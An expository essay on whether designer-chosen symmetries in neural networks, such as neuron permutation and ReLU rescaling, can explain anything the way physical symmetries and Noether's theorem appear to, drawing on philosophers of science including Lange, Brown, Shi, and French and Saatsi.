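# Symmetries Chosen by Designers and Symmetries Found in Nature: What Each Can Explain

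## What a symmetry is, and what explaining by symmetry would require

In mathematics and the sciences, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves some specified feature of a thing, a law or a function unchanged. Rotating a snowflake by 60 degrees leaves its outline unchanged, so that rotation is a symmetry of its shape. Physicists use a theorem that Emmy Noether proved in 1918 to derive conservation laws from symmetries, and they also use symmetry to decide which laws are worth considering. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI, have symmetries too, but these come from the engineers who design them, usually as a by-product of decisions made for other reasons. It is unclear whether such symmetries can explain anything, as symmetries in physics seem to, or only describe the networks built to have them.

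The symmetry of an object differs from the symmetry of a law. Brading and Castellani (2007), in *Symmetries and Invariances in Classical Physics*, illustrate this with a chair. A chair looks different after a quarter turn, so it lacks that rotational symmetry. The laws of mechanics that govern how the chair slides or topples have this symmetry because they are the same in every direction. A symmetry of a law turns one motion the law allows into another it allows, and neither motion has to look symmetrical.

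### How a network computes and how it trains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Its units, called neurons, each take in several numbers, multiply each by a weight, add the results and a constant called the bias, and put the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so relu(5) = 5 and relu(−1) = 0. Hidden neurons are the ones between the input and the output. A hidden neuron's incoming weights multiply the numbers that enter it, and its outgoing weights multiply the number it passes on. The architecture is everything the engineer fixes in advance: the number of neurons, the connections, and each neuron's activation function.

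Training sets the network's weights. The engineer picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on example data, and lowers it by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction, in proportion to that rate. It repeats this, often millions of times. A setting called the learning rate scales the steps. Gradient flow is the idealized version in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights follow a smooth path. Theorists like it because it lets them treat training as motion under a law and study it with calculus.

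### Two hidden neurons, worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. Neuron A has incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 4. Neuron B has incoming weights 3 and −1 and outgoing weight −2. The network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 4·relu(x₁ + 2x₂) − 2·relu(3x₁ − x₂).

For the input (1, 2), neuron A gives relu(5) = 5 and neuron B gives relu(1) = 1, so the output is 20 − 2 = 18.

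Swapping neuron A's three weights with neuron B's changes the stored list of weights from (1, 2, 4, 3, −1, −2) to (3, −1, −2, 1, 2, 4), which is a different point in the space of possible weights. The output for (1, 2) becomes −2 + 20, which is still 18. The output for every other input also stays the same, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

We can also return the neurons to their original positions, then double A's incoming weights to 2 and 4 and halve its outgoing weight to 2. For the input (1, 2), neuron A now gives relu(10) = 10 and contributes 2 × 10 = 20, so the output is again 18. For every input, 2·relu(2x₁ + 4x₂) equals 4·relu(x₁ + 2x₂), because relu(az) = a·relu(z) for any positive a. The factor a has to be positive. With a = −1 and z = 5, for example, relu(az) is 0 but a·relu(z) is −5.

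Both changes are parameter symmetries, which change a network's weights without changing its output for any input. The permutation symmetry reorders hidden neurons together with their weights, and the rescaling symmetry multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. A layer of ten hidden neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and each neuron can be rescaled by any positive number, so an enormous number of weight settings compute the same function. As Cosma Shalizi notes in his notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), statisticians call such weights "un-identified" because no amount of input-output data could distinguish one setting from its equivalents.

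Each symmetry comes from a particular choice in the architecture. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalog these symmetries component by component in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The table lists five of them, each with a change that would remove it.

| Design choice | Change of weights that leaves the output alone | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The same activation function for every neuron in a layer | Reorder the neurons with all their weights | Different activation functions for different neurons |
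| ReLU | Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it | An S-shaped activation such as tanh |
| tanh | Flip the sign of all a neuron's weights, incoming and outgoing | ReLU |
| No activation function (a linear network) | Mix the hidden neurons by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer | Almost any nonlinear activation |
| Batch normalization, which brings each neuron's summed input to a standard spread | Multiply the incoming weights by a positive number, with nothing to compensate | Leaving the normalization out |

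We can check the removals on the small network. If neuron A keeps ReLU and neuron B uses tanh, the output for (1, 2) is about 18.5. Swapping the two neurons' weights changes it to about 2.0, so the permutation symmetry is gone. If both neurons use tanh, the swap no longer changes the output, but doubling A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight changes it from about 2.5 to about 0.5.

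The table's last row shows a scale symmetry, a parameter symmetry that multiplies a set of weights with no compensating change elsewhere. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, inherit symmetries from their parts in the same way. Their attention heads, parallel components that determine which parts of a text bear on which, can swap places just as neurons can.

"Chosen" slightly overstates how deliberate these symmetries are. Engineers seldom pick ReLU for its rescaling symmetry, and ReLU networks can have further symmetries that nobody listed beforehand. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron relu(ax + b) with a = 0, which outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1, even though no rescaling turns one setting into the other. For tanh networks, by contrast, mathematicians have proved under fairly general conditions that reordering and sign flips account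 for all the redundancy.

The choice of activation function also matters for interpreting trained networks. Shalizi argues that if hidden neurons could be mixed freely, as in a linear network, it would be a mistake to say that neuron 37 stands for somebody's grandmother, because an equivalent network would have no such neuron. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out the symmetries that different activation functions allow and speculate that ReLU's symmetries may justify the common practice of studying neurons one at a time, since they reorder and rescale neurons without mixing them.

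Networks that compute the same function can still respond differently to training, because gradient descent acts on the weights and the function changes only as a result. Suppose the correct answer for (1, 2) is 10 and the loss is the squared error. One training step at a learning rate of 0.001 takes the output of both the original and the swapped network from 18 to about 16.0, but takes the rescaled network's output to about 15.8. The difference arises because the step for an outgoing weight is proportional to its neuron's output, which rescaling has doubled from 5 to 10. So swapping neurons is a symmetry of both the function and the training rule, in the sense in which laws have symmetries, while rescaling preserves the function and the loss but changes what training does next. This is one reason to suspect that parameter symmetries might matter for more than keeping track of which networks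 are equivalent.

### Symmetries of inputs and of data

Unlike parameter symmetries, which concern the weights, equivariance concerns the input. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way. For example, if a molecule is rotated, an equivariant network's predicted forces on its atoms rotate too. When the output should stay the same, as with the molecule's energy, the property is called invariance.

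The two-neuron network has no such symmetry. Exchanging its inputs, from (1, 2) to (2, 1), lowers the output from 18 to 6. An engineer could build the invariance in by forcing each neuron's two incoming weights to be equal, since the output would then depend only on x₁ + x₂. The invariance would hold for every setting of the remaining weights, trained or untrained.

A data symmetry is a symmetry of the network's training data. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the term. The correct answers may respect a transformation, as a molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule is rotated. Or the distribution of the data may respect it, so that an example and its transformed version are equally likely. Baseballs appear in photographs at every angle, but coffee mugs mostly have the handle at the side. In handwriting, the correct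 answer can depend on orientation, as with a 6 and a 9.

One meaning of symmetry can hold in a dataset where the other clearly fails. Lawrence and colleagues took QM9, a standard collection of about 133,000 small organic molecules, rotated half of them at random and trained a small network to identify the rotated ones. If the collection had no preferred orientations, no classifier could do better than 50% on molecules it had not seen. Theirs scored 98.3%. The energies in QM9 do not depend on orientation, but the coordinates do have preferred directions, probably because the software that generated them lines molecules up by default. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) warns that a model built on a false symmetry assumption can do much worse than one with no symmetry built in.

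Not every data symmetry is useful, though. *A method to challenge symmetries in data with self-supervised learning* (2021) notes that any set of n equally likely items has n! symmetries, one for each way of shuffling them. A claim that data are symmetric is therefore informative only if it specifies the transformation.

### Symmetries that follow by proof and symmetries that could fail

The mirror symmetry of physical law, known as parity, is the standard case of a symmetry principle that turned out to be false. From 1925 physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process could also happen. In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, Lee and Yang (1956) found good evidence for parity in the electromagnetic and strong forces. For the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, they wrote that parity was "only an extrapolated hypothesis unsupported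 by experimental evidence". Physicists had made many measurements of such decays, but none had recorded a quantity that changes sign in a mirror, so none could have shown a violation.

*Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) reports one of the tests that Lee and Yang had proposed. According to NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics*, the team cooled radioactive cobalt to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero, lined up the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field, and counted the electrons emitted in each direction along the spin axis. A mirror parallel to that axis reverses the spin but not the electron's direction of travel, so parity conservation requires equal numbers in both directions. More electrons came out against the spin than along it, and the asymmetry was as large as possible. Wolfgang Pauli, a leading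 theorist, called the news total nonsense and wanted the experiment repeated.

Physicists have kept testing symmetries since then. One of these, called CP, combines mirror reflection with an exchange of matter and antimatter. It failed in 1964 in the decays of certain mesons, particles made of a quark and an antiquark. The LHCb collaboration's *Observation of charge-parity symmetry breaking in baryon decays* (2025) reported the first failure among baryons, the family that includes protons and neutrons. The decay rates of one baryon and its antiparticle differed by 2.45%, a result 5.2 standard deviations from zero.

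Adding a reversal of time gives CPT, and no violation of it has been found so far. *Stringent limits on CPT- and Lorentz-invariance violation from B_s^0 meson decays* (2026), from the same collaboration, used about 378,500 decays to look for one and found values compatible with no violation. The team also checked whether the result varied as the Earth turned relative to the stars, as it would if space had a preferred direction. Kostelecký and Russell (2008) collect the limits from the many such searches in *Data Tables for Lorentz and CPT Violation*, which they still update.

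Nothing like this could happen to the permutation symmetry of a network, which follows from the architecture by a short proof, whatever the data and weights. If a programmer ran the swapped network above and got 19, she would look for a bug. Since no experiment could count against a parameter symmetry, it is unclear how one could explain how training goes or why networks work. A skeptic can fairly ask whether "the network has permutation symmetry" amounts to more than "addition can be done in any order".

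But physics also has symmetries of this safe kind. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, call them passive symmetries. They come from an investigator's arbitrary choices of description, such as the units or the direction of the axes, and are true by definition. Active symmetries have to be established by observation. For example, the way a protein folds does not depend on the coordinates used to describe it, and this symmetry is passive, so it needs no experiment. It would be an active symmetry if the protein also folded the same way whether it pointed up or down in the Earth's gravity, which might be false.

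Passive symmetries can still help explain things when combined with an empirical assumption. If a mass m is dropped from a height h where gravity has strength g, and only those three quantities matter, the time to reach the ground must be a plain number times √(h/g), because no other combination of them comes out in seconds. We can therefore infer that the time doesn't depend on the mass without experiments on falling bodies. But the assumption that only those three quantities matter can be wrong. With air resistance, for example, other quantities matter too, and the formula fails.

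Villar and colleagues also trained a network to predict the motion of two masses joined by springs. They built in the passive symmetry under rotated axes, left gravity out of the inputs, and gave the model one unknown vector to adjust in training. The vector ended up within 0.00016 radians of the true direction of gravity. The symmetry alone did not reveal gravity, because the researchers had also supplied the unknown vector, but the model had to learn the vector's direction in training.

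Permutation symmetry looks passive in this sense, since the order in which we list the neurons is pure convention. Rescaling is harder to classify because it changes the next training step. In either case, a provable symmetry may still help explain something, but any surprising consequence must also depend on a further premise, so we should look for that premise.

### Five questions for every case

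Philosophers disagree about what makes something an explanation, but we can make much of the comparison between physics and networks by asking five fairly plain questions.

1. Where does the symmetry come from? A designer may have put it in, on purpose or not. It may come from a convention for writing things down, or observers may have found it in nature or in data.

2. What would change if it were absent? If a result would have been the same without the symmetry, the symmetry does not explain it. Here networks have an advantage over physics. Nobody can switch off the rotational symmetry of mechanics to see what happens, whereas an engineer can replace ReLU with tanh and train again, and researchers have run experiments that remove symmetries on purpose. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes a broader point in the same spirit: the ingredients of a deep learning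 system are explicit and measurable, and nothing about the learning process is hidden. One difficulty is that replacing an activation function changes other things besides the symmetry.

3. What else must be assumed to get the result? Archimedes argued that equal weights at equal distances must balance, because nothing favors one side. The argument needs the premise that nothing else about the two sides matters, and the falling mass needs a complete list of quantities. For a network, the extra premises might be infinitely small steps or a particular training rule.

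4. Does it predict anything that was not built in? That the swapped network outputs 18 is only the definition over again. A claim about where the weights go during training, or about which trained networks can be combined, would be something further, and it could be wrong.

5. How far beyond the systems built to have it does the result reach? The rotational symmetry of mechanics covers every chair, including those nobody has made yet. A theorem that relies on relu(az) = a·relu(z) covers networks whose activation functions satisfy that equation, and whether anything like it holds for the others is a separate matter that takes its own proof or its own experiment.

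## Conservation laws in physics

The best-known symmetries that appear to explain something come from physics. A conserved quantity is a function of a system's state that stays constant as the system evolves, and physicists usually trace the important ones to symmetries of the laws. Lange (2007), in *Laws and meta-laws of nature*, lists ten pairs of symmetries and conserved quantities in classical mechanics. The laws are the same at all times, which is paired with constant energy. They are the same in all places, which is paired with constant momentum along each of three directions. They are also the same in every orientation, which is paired with constant angular momentum about each of three axes, and at every steady velocity, which is paired with the three constant components of the velocity of a system's center of mass.

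Everyone accepts that symmetries are paired with conservation laws, but they disagree about whether the symmetry is the reason for the conservation law. The answer depends on what a symmetry must be like to explain anything.

### What Noether proved

Noether's first theorem applies to systems whose motion follows from a single formula, the Lagrangian L. In simple cases L is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Adding up L over time along a possible path gives a number called the action. On the path that the system really takes, tiny changes to the path leave the action unchanged to first order. This condition, Hamilton's principle, yields an equation of motion for each coordinate q, where q̇ is the rate at which q changes:

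d/dt(∂L/∂q̇) = ∂L/∂q.

For a falling ball this is just Newton's F = ma.

Now shift every coordinate qᵢ slightly, by ε·ξᵢ, where ε is a small number and ξᵢ gives the direction and relative size of the shift. If L stays the same, then the quantity

Q = Σ ξᵢ·∂L/∂q̇ᵢ

is constant along every path that satisfies the equations of motion. The proof is short. The shift changes L by ε·Σ(ξᵢ·∂L/∂qᵢ + ξ̇ᵢ·∂L/∂q̇ᵢ). On an actual path, the equation of motion lets us replace ∂L/∂qᵢ with d/dt(∂L/∂q̇ᵢ), and the whole sum becomes ε·dQ/dt. So if L doesn't change under the shift, Q doesn't change over time. Noether's own version is broader. It covers fields as well as particles, includes shifts in time (which give energy), and lets L change by a term that affects only the ends of the path.

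The theorem has conditions, and some of them will matter for neural networks. The symmetry must be continuous, which excludes mirror reflection because there is no such thing as a slight reflection. The system must have a Lagrangian, and the symmetry must be a symmetry of the action, not just of the equations of motion.

The theorem does not apply to some systems with friction. A ball drifting through still, uniform syrup slows down according to m·dv/dt = −c·v. Neither the ball's position nor the time appears in this equation, so it has both shift symmetries, yet the ball loses momentum and energy. Lange, who gives a similar example, points out that friction depends on speed and so does not come from a potential energy. Physicists don't treat this as evidence against the conservation laws because friction is not a fundamental force. The ball's lost energy and momentum pass to the molecules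 of the syrup.

### Two carts and a spring

Take two particles on a line, with masses m₁ and m₂, positions x₁ and x₂, and velocities v₁ and v₂. Suppose their potential energy U depends only on their separation. Then

L = ½m₁v₁² + ½m₂v₂² − U(x₁ − x₂).

Moving both particles by the same ε changes neither their separation nor their velocities, so L stays the same. Both ξs equal 1, and Noether's formula gives Q = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, the total momentum.

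For example, suppose a compressed spring pushes apart two carts of 1 kg and 3 kg that start at rest on a frictionless track. Whenever the light cart is moving left at 6 m/s, the heavy one is moving right at 2 m/s, and the total momentum is still zero. This is true for a stiff spring, a weak one, or one with an unusual force law.

We can get the same result from Newton's law without Noether. The force on each cart is minus the slope of U with respect to that cart's position, so the total momentum P changes at the rate

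dP/dt = −(∂U/∂x₁ + ∂U/∂x₂).

If U depends only on the separation, the two slopes cancel. Suppose a second spring, of stiffness k, ties the light cart to a wall. It adds ½k·x₁² to U, with x₁ measured from that spring's relaxed position. Shifting both carts now stretches or squeezes the wall spring, so the symmetry is gone and the total momentum changes at the rate −k·x₁.

We can also use the equation for dP/dt to derive the symmetry from the conservation law. If P is constant wherever the carts start, then ∂U/∂x₁ + ∂U/∂x₂ must be zero everywhere, which is the condition for U to stay the same when both carts shift by the same distance. Lange spells out a derivation of this kind because textbooks leave it out. Noether stressed that her theorem has a converse, and mathematicians have since shown that symmetries of the action and conservation laws match one to one, provided that we count those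 that differ only trivially as the same.

So we cannot tell from the mathematics which of the two explains the other. In a familiar example from the philosophy of explanation, we can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow and the Sun's angle as easily as the shadow's length from the height, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. Anyone who claims that symmetries explain conservation laws needs a reason from outside the theorem. Lange also gives a historical argument for looking outside it, since Lagrange in 1811 and Hamilton in 1834 were already explaining conservation laws by symmetries, long before Noether.

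### Lange's answer: laws about laws

Marc Lange, a philosopher of science, bases the reason on what would have happened under other circumstances. He begins with the difference between ordinary laws and accidents. No gold cube is larger than a cubic mile, but there might have been one if somebody very rich had wanted it. Nothing travels faster than light, and nothing would have even if people had built more powerful accelerators.

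Lange calls a set of truths stable if all of them would still have held under any supposition consistent with the set, and he argues that the laws form such a set. This avoids the circularity of defining laws as the truths that would still have held under every supposition consistent with the laws. A set that includes an accidental truth is not stable unless it includes every other fact as well. For example, a certain car accelerates at a certain rate when the driver presses the pedal by an inch. That might have been false if the engine had been different, so a stable set containing this fact must also contain the facts about the engine, then the facts about the factory that built it, and so on without end.

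Lange then applies the same reasoning to symmetry principles. According to a symmetry principle, every law either stays the same under a certain transformation or follows from laws that do. The principle might hold simply because gravity and electricity both happen to have the symmetry and there are no other forces, in which case Lange calls it a byproduct. Or it might be a meta-law, a law about laws, which would still have held if gravity had fallen off with the cube of distance or if there had been some further force. In his view, only a meta-law can explain a conservation law that limits which forces are possible.

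Lange uses an example from the physicist Eugene Wigner to show that conservation laws do not explain symmetries in turn. In a world where force was proportional to velocity, F = mv, instead of to acceleration, a ball released on the side of a bowl would creep to the bottom and stop, where under Newton's law it would roll back and forth forever. The laws of this world could still be the same at all times and places, but energy would not be constant. (Gradient flow has this form too, with the downhill slope of the loss in place of the force.) Because the symmetry in time could survive this change in the law of motion while energy conservation would not, Lange concludes that symmetries have a stronger kind of necessity than conservation laws, and that a symmetry together with the actual law of motion makes the conservation law inevitable.

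He describes what difference it would make if a symmetry were a meta-law, and leaves it to scientists to find out whether any particular symmetry is one.

### Constraints and coincidences

Lange (2012), in *There sweep great general principles which all the laws seem to follow*, draws a parallel distinction among conservation laws. Gravitational and electric forces both conserve energy. This may be a coincidence, with each force conserving energy because of its own force law. Or energy conservation may be a constraint, so that both forces conserve energy because no force that failed to do so was possible. Either way, the agreement follows from the laws, so it is not an accident in the ordinary sense.

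His analogy is with two judges who, in separate trials, each sentence someone to more than five years for possessing 100 kilograms of marijuana. If each judge chose the sentence independently after weighing the facts, the similarity is a coincidence. If a statute imposes a five-year minimum, the statute explains why both sentences are at least that long, and an account of each judge's reasoning would mislead us about why they agree.

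The distinction affects which calculations count as explanations. Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, works through Archimedes' principle, by which water pushes a submerged body upward with a force equal to the weight of the water displaced. Suppose a 5 kg stone displaces 2 kg of water, and we slowly raise it a distance d underwater. The stone gains gravitational energy 5gd, where g is the strength of gravity. In effect, 2 kg of water moves down by d to fill the space the stone left, and loses 2gd. Our work supplies the difference, 3gd, so we pull with a force of only 3g. The water must supply the other 2g, which is the weight of the displaced water.

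A longer derivation adds up the water pressure on the stone's top and bottom to show how the upward push arises. It must assume that water left alone in a tank does not start circulating. If energy conservation is a constraint, it explains why the water stays still, because a force that set still water circulating would create energy from nothing. If energy conservation is a coincidence, the explanation must come from the particular forces acting on the water, and the general law adds nothing.

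Scientists' treatment of evidence can show whether they regard a conservation law as a possible constraint on all forces or as a coincidence. When physicists studied radioactivity in the first decade of the twentieth century, they were reluctant to conclude that it violated energy conservation, although they had no theory of the forces involved. Lange argues that this reluctance makes sense only if they thought energy conservation might be a constraint. If it were a coincidence, the fact that gravity and electricity conserve energy would be no evidence that a new force does too.

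### Objections to giving symmetries priority

Brown and Holland (2004), in *Dynamical versus variational symmetries*, argue that Noether's theorem establishes only a correlation between the symmetry and the conservation law. Both follow from the equations of motion, and neither explains the other. For the carts, this means the fact to cite is the form of U, from which we can read off both.

Many physicists nonetheless talk as if symmetries came first. Brown (2020), in *Do symmetries "explain" conservation laws?*, argues that there are practical reasons for favoring symmetries, although these do not strictly justify treating them as explanations. On this view, physicists usually derive conservation laws from symmetries because it is convenient. With the carts, for example, it is obvious that U(x₁ − x₂) stays the same when both carts shift by the same distance, but finding that m₁v₁ + m₂v₂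 is constant takes some calculation. In a more complicated system, a symmetry may be easy to see even when the conserved quantity is hard to guess.

One could also treat symmetries as byproducts of conserved quantities. Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes a system by positions and momenta, gives this view some support, because each conserved quantity generates a transformation that is a symmetry. Momentum generates shifts in position, and angular momentum generates rotations. One could then take the conservation of momentum as basic and say that the laws are the same at every position as a result. But this view faces the same flagpole problem as its rival, since each symmetry also yields a conserved quantity. Its defenders would need an independent reason to put the quantities first, and Lange's F = mv world, where the laws are symmetric in time but energy is not conserved, counts against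 them if we accept such examples at all.

Sheldon Smith objected to Lange in 2008 with an example that Shi, in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?* (2025), examines in detail. A weight on springs moves in a plane, with units chosen so that its equations of motion are q̈₁ = −q₁ and q̈₂ = −q₂, where the two dots stand for acceleration. The usual Lagrangian for it is

L = ½(q̇₁² + q̇₂² − q₁² − q₂²),

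but the following one gives the same equations of motion:

L̃ = q̇₁q̇₂ − q₁q₂.

Rotating the plane leaves L unchanged, and the corresponding conserved quantity is angular momentum. Rotation changes L̃, but L̃ stays the same under a "squeeze", which multiplies q₁ by a positive number and divides q₂ by the same number, much as the rescaling symmetry of a ReLU network does with a neuron's weights. Applying Noether's formula to the squeeze gives q₁q̇₂ − q₂q̇₁, which again has the form of angular momentum. Smith concluded that angular momentum can be constant without rotational symmetry, and that there is therefore no reason to treat rotational symmetry as more fundamental.

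Shi replies that the example fails on either reading. If L and L̃ describe the same system, then the squeeze is really a rotation, because a change of variables involving imaginary numbers turns one into the other. If they describe different systems, the quantity conserved in the unusual one is not angular momentum, because the two Lagrangians define momentum differently. This last claim is questionable, because the two conserved quantities are identical when expressed in positions and velocities. Shi's reply therefore works only if what counts as angular momentum depends on the Lagrangian's definition of momentum and not on the visible motion. At the least, Smith's example shows that the symmetry we pair with a conserved quantity can depend on how we choose to write the theory.

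Shi then raises a different objection to Lange that is harder to answer. She asks which symmetry is supposed to provide the explanation. This matters for the weight on springs, where doubling both coordinates turns any possible motion into another and is therefore a symmetry of the equations of motion. But doubling them multiplies L by four, so it is not a symmetry of the action, and Noether's theorem gives no conserved quantity for it.

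If the explanation comes from a symmetry of the action, Noether's theorem and its converse tie that symmetry to its conservation law, so it is hard to see how either could be more secure than the other. Lange's F = mv world does not show how, because Wigner showed that it has no Lagrangian and therefore no action to be symmetrical. The equations of motion in that world still have a symmetry, but if that is the symmetry Lange means, the derivation of the conservation law does not use it.

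The doubling example shows that a symmetry of the equations of motion is not always a symmetry of the action, even when the system has a Lagrangian. A defender of Lange therefore cannot rely on the general claim that it always is, which Shi calls a conjecture. The claim may hold for the symmetries of space and time that Lange cares about, but somebody would have to show why.

Shi also describes a case where energy stays constant although the fundamental laws single out a moment in time. The case relies on the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen's proposal to treat the initial quantum state of the universe as a law. The proposal is controversial, and Shi uses it only to show that energy can in principle be conserved even if the laws don't treat all times alike.

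### French and Saatsi: explaining by dependence

In *Symmetries and Explanatory Dependencies in Physics*, Steven French and Juha Saatsi (2018) give an account of explanation that does not rely on a hierarchy of laws. They hold that to explain something is to show what it depends on, that is, how it would have been different if other things had been different. This relation is called counterfactual dependence. A symmetry can explain an outcome if the outcome depends on it in this way.

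French and Saatsi's main example is a particle moving around a center that attracts it equally from all directions, as a planet moves around a spherical star. The planet's angular momentum is constant, so its orbit stays in one plane. If we replaced the sphere with a flattened body, only the angular momentum about that body's axis would generally be constant, and the orbit could leave its plane. We can use the theory to work out what would be constant for many other shapes. But we can change which quantities are constant only by changing the masses, charges or shapes that produce the forces. French and Saatsi think this is why the symmetry of the forces explains which quantities are constant, and not the reverse, even though each can be derived from the other.

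Brown and Holland might object that in such cases we change the forces, and the symmetry merely changes with them. French and Saatsi's discussion of a simple balance suggests a reply. A balance stays level for any pair of forces that turn it equally in opposite directions, so the particular forces don't matter. Similarly, the carts' momentum is constant for every U that depends only on separation, so the stiffness of the spring makes no difference.

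The account is less secure when the system is the whole universe, whose symmetries nobody can change. French and Saatsi think we extend our reasoning from systems we can change to the one we can't, and that the result is still an explanation, though not a causal one. They also admit that their account probably cannot explain why gravity and electricity share the same symmetries, a question that may have no scientific answer. Lange's meta-laws are meant to answer that question.

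French and Saatsi apply the same idea to a symmetry that looks as empty as reordering hidden neurons. Two ordinary balls can go into two boxes in four ways. Exchanging two quantum particles of the same kind does not produce a new arrangement, so they have at most three. The mathematical description of electrons' joint state also changes sign whenever two of them swap, so no two electrons can be in the same state. If each box has only one state, two electrons can be arranged in only one way.

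This rule, the Pauli exclusion principle, explains why a dying star like the Sun stops collapsing when it is about the size of the Earth. As the star shrinks, its electrons fill the low energy levels and the rest have to occupy higher ones, until squeezing the star further would take more energy than gravity can provide. If electrons could share a state, as photons can, the collapse would not stop there. To explain why it stops, we need to know not only that exchanging two identical things makes no difference, but also that the sign changes, a fact about electrons that could have been otherwise.

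### A symmetry that somebody can switch off

If the wall spring has a hook, somebody can attach it to the light cart or leave it off. That person then chooses whether the carts are symmetric under a shared shift, as a designer chooses the symmetries of a neural network.

For French and Saatsi, this is the easiest kind of case. We can unhook the spring and see the total momentum become constant, then hook it up again and see the momentum vary. Being able to switch a symmetry off gives us the best evidence we could have that something depends on it, provided that the switch changes nothing else that matters. Attaching the spring also adds a force, but we could attach many different springs to the wall and get the same contrast, so it is reasonable to credit the symmetry.

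Lange's account suggests the opposite. A symmetry that would have been absent if somebody had moved a hook is a byproduct of which springs are attached, not a meta-law, so the explanation should cite the springs. Yet in his own analogy, a minimum-sentence statute explains why two judges agreed, even though legislators wrote it and could repeal it. By the same reasoning, a designer's rule that every part must have a certain symmetry could explain why the parts share that symmetry, even though the rule is not a law of nature. This extends Lange's view, since he offers the statute only as an analogy and does not make this argument himself.

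Brown's view hardly changes, because moving the hook alters the equations of motion, and the symmetry and the conserved quantity appear or disappear together as a result. Looking for the symmetry is still useful, since it is often easier to spot. The hook is harder to explain on the reverse view, which puts conserved quantities first, because we can't make momentum constant directly and get the symmetry as a side effect. Shi's question would also apply to any such change, namely whether it removes a symmetry of the action or only one of the equations of motion.

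### Two predictions

Physicists can also use a symmetry to work out what to look for, and this use is harder to dismiss as redescription. In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently proposed that the strong force has an approximate symmetry, SU(3). This symmetry allows only families of particles of certain sizes, including 8, 10 and 27. By the summer of 1962 physicists knew of nine short-lived particles that fitted a family of ten with one member missing.

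If the symmetry had been exact, all ten particles would have had the same mass. Instead, the nine known particles fell into three groups, at about 1,238, 1,385 and 1,530 MeV (the proton's mass is 938 MeV). The steps between them were 147 and 145 MeV. Gell-Mann expected another step of about the same size, because the simplest way to break the symmetry produces equal steps. At a conference in Geneva in July 1962, he predicted a particle, which he called the omega-minus, with a mass near 1,680 MeV, negative charge and a strangeness of −3. Strangeness is a whole number that physicists assign to particles according to how they are produced and decay, and nobody had seen a particle with that value.

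A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory took roughly 100,000 photographs of particle tracks to look for the omega-minus, a particle Murray Gell-Mann had predicted using SU(3) symmetry. In February 1964 they reported one, with a mass of 1,686 MeV, give or take 12. The symmetry alone could not have produced this prediction, because Gell-Mann also had to assume that nine known particles belonged to a family of 10 rather than 27, and that the symmetry fails in a regular way.

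The same year, Gell-Mann and George Zweig proposed that such particles consist of quarks. The family of ten contains every combination of three quarks chosen from three kinds, and each step up in mass replaces a lighter quark with a strange quark. The strong force acts on the three kinds in the same way, but SU(3) is only approximate because their masses differ. In Lange's terms it is a byproduct. Experimenters could still use it to work out what to look for and roughly how heavy it would be, so a symmetry does not have to be fundamental to yield a risky prediction that comes true.

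Physicists had discovered a few years earlier that mirror symmetry does not always hold. Doubts began with two particles, then called theta and tau, that had the same mass and lifetime as far as anyone could measure. The theta decayed into two pions and the tau into three, and these outcomes behave oppositely under mirror reflection. If mirror symmetry held for the weak force, theta and tau had to be different particles whose masses and lifetimes matched by an unexplained coincidence. If the weak force violated the symmetry, they could be the same particle, and physicists now identify both as the K meson.

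Lee and Yang submitted their paper questioning mirror symmetry in June 1956, and Wu's team submitted its cobalt result the following January. Lange uses the episode to show that physicists had treated the symmetry as a possible requirement on all forces, though it turned out not to be one. They took the good evidence for it in other forces as evidence about the weak force too, which would make little sense if they had thought that each force had or lacked the symmetry for its own reasons.

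Shi concludes that a symmetry's standing among physicists is poor evidence of whether it is a meta-law, since parity once looked as good a candidate as any. Lange can answer that a principle that turns out to be false was never a meta-law, but then we may have no way of telling which of today's symmetries are meta-laws.

### Approximate and accidental symmetries

Even the symmetries of space and time are less universal than they appear in classical mechanics. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter and energy curve spacetime, and many of the spacetimes the theory allows change over time or differ from place to place. A spacetime that lacks one of these symmetries also lacks the corresponding conserved total. In regions where the curvature is slight, the symmetries hold almost exactly, which is why energy and momentum conservation work so well in a laboratory.

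Other symmetries may be exact, or nearly so, without being basic. In the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and their forces apart from gravity, protons and neutrons have a baryon number of 1 and their antiparticles have −1. The total has stayed the same in every observed reaction. The proton is the lightest particle with a baryon number other than zero, and an isolated particle can decay only into lighter ones, so if baryon number is always conserved, the proton can never decay. Physicists have looked for such decays since 1996 with Super-Kamiokande, a 50,000-ton water detector in Japan. By 2020 their results had put the proton's average lifetime above 10³⁴ years for one of the most likely kinds of decay.

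Physicists specified the Standard Model's particles and symmetries without requiring that baryon number be conserved. It turned out that none of the simplest interactions these allow changes baryon number. Steven Weinberg called this kind of symmetry accidental. Baryon number conservation may fail at energies far higher than any experiment has reached, and many proposed theories beyond the Standard Model predict that protons eventually decay.

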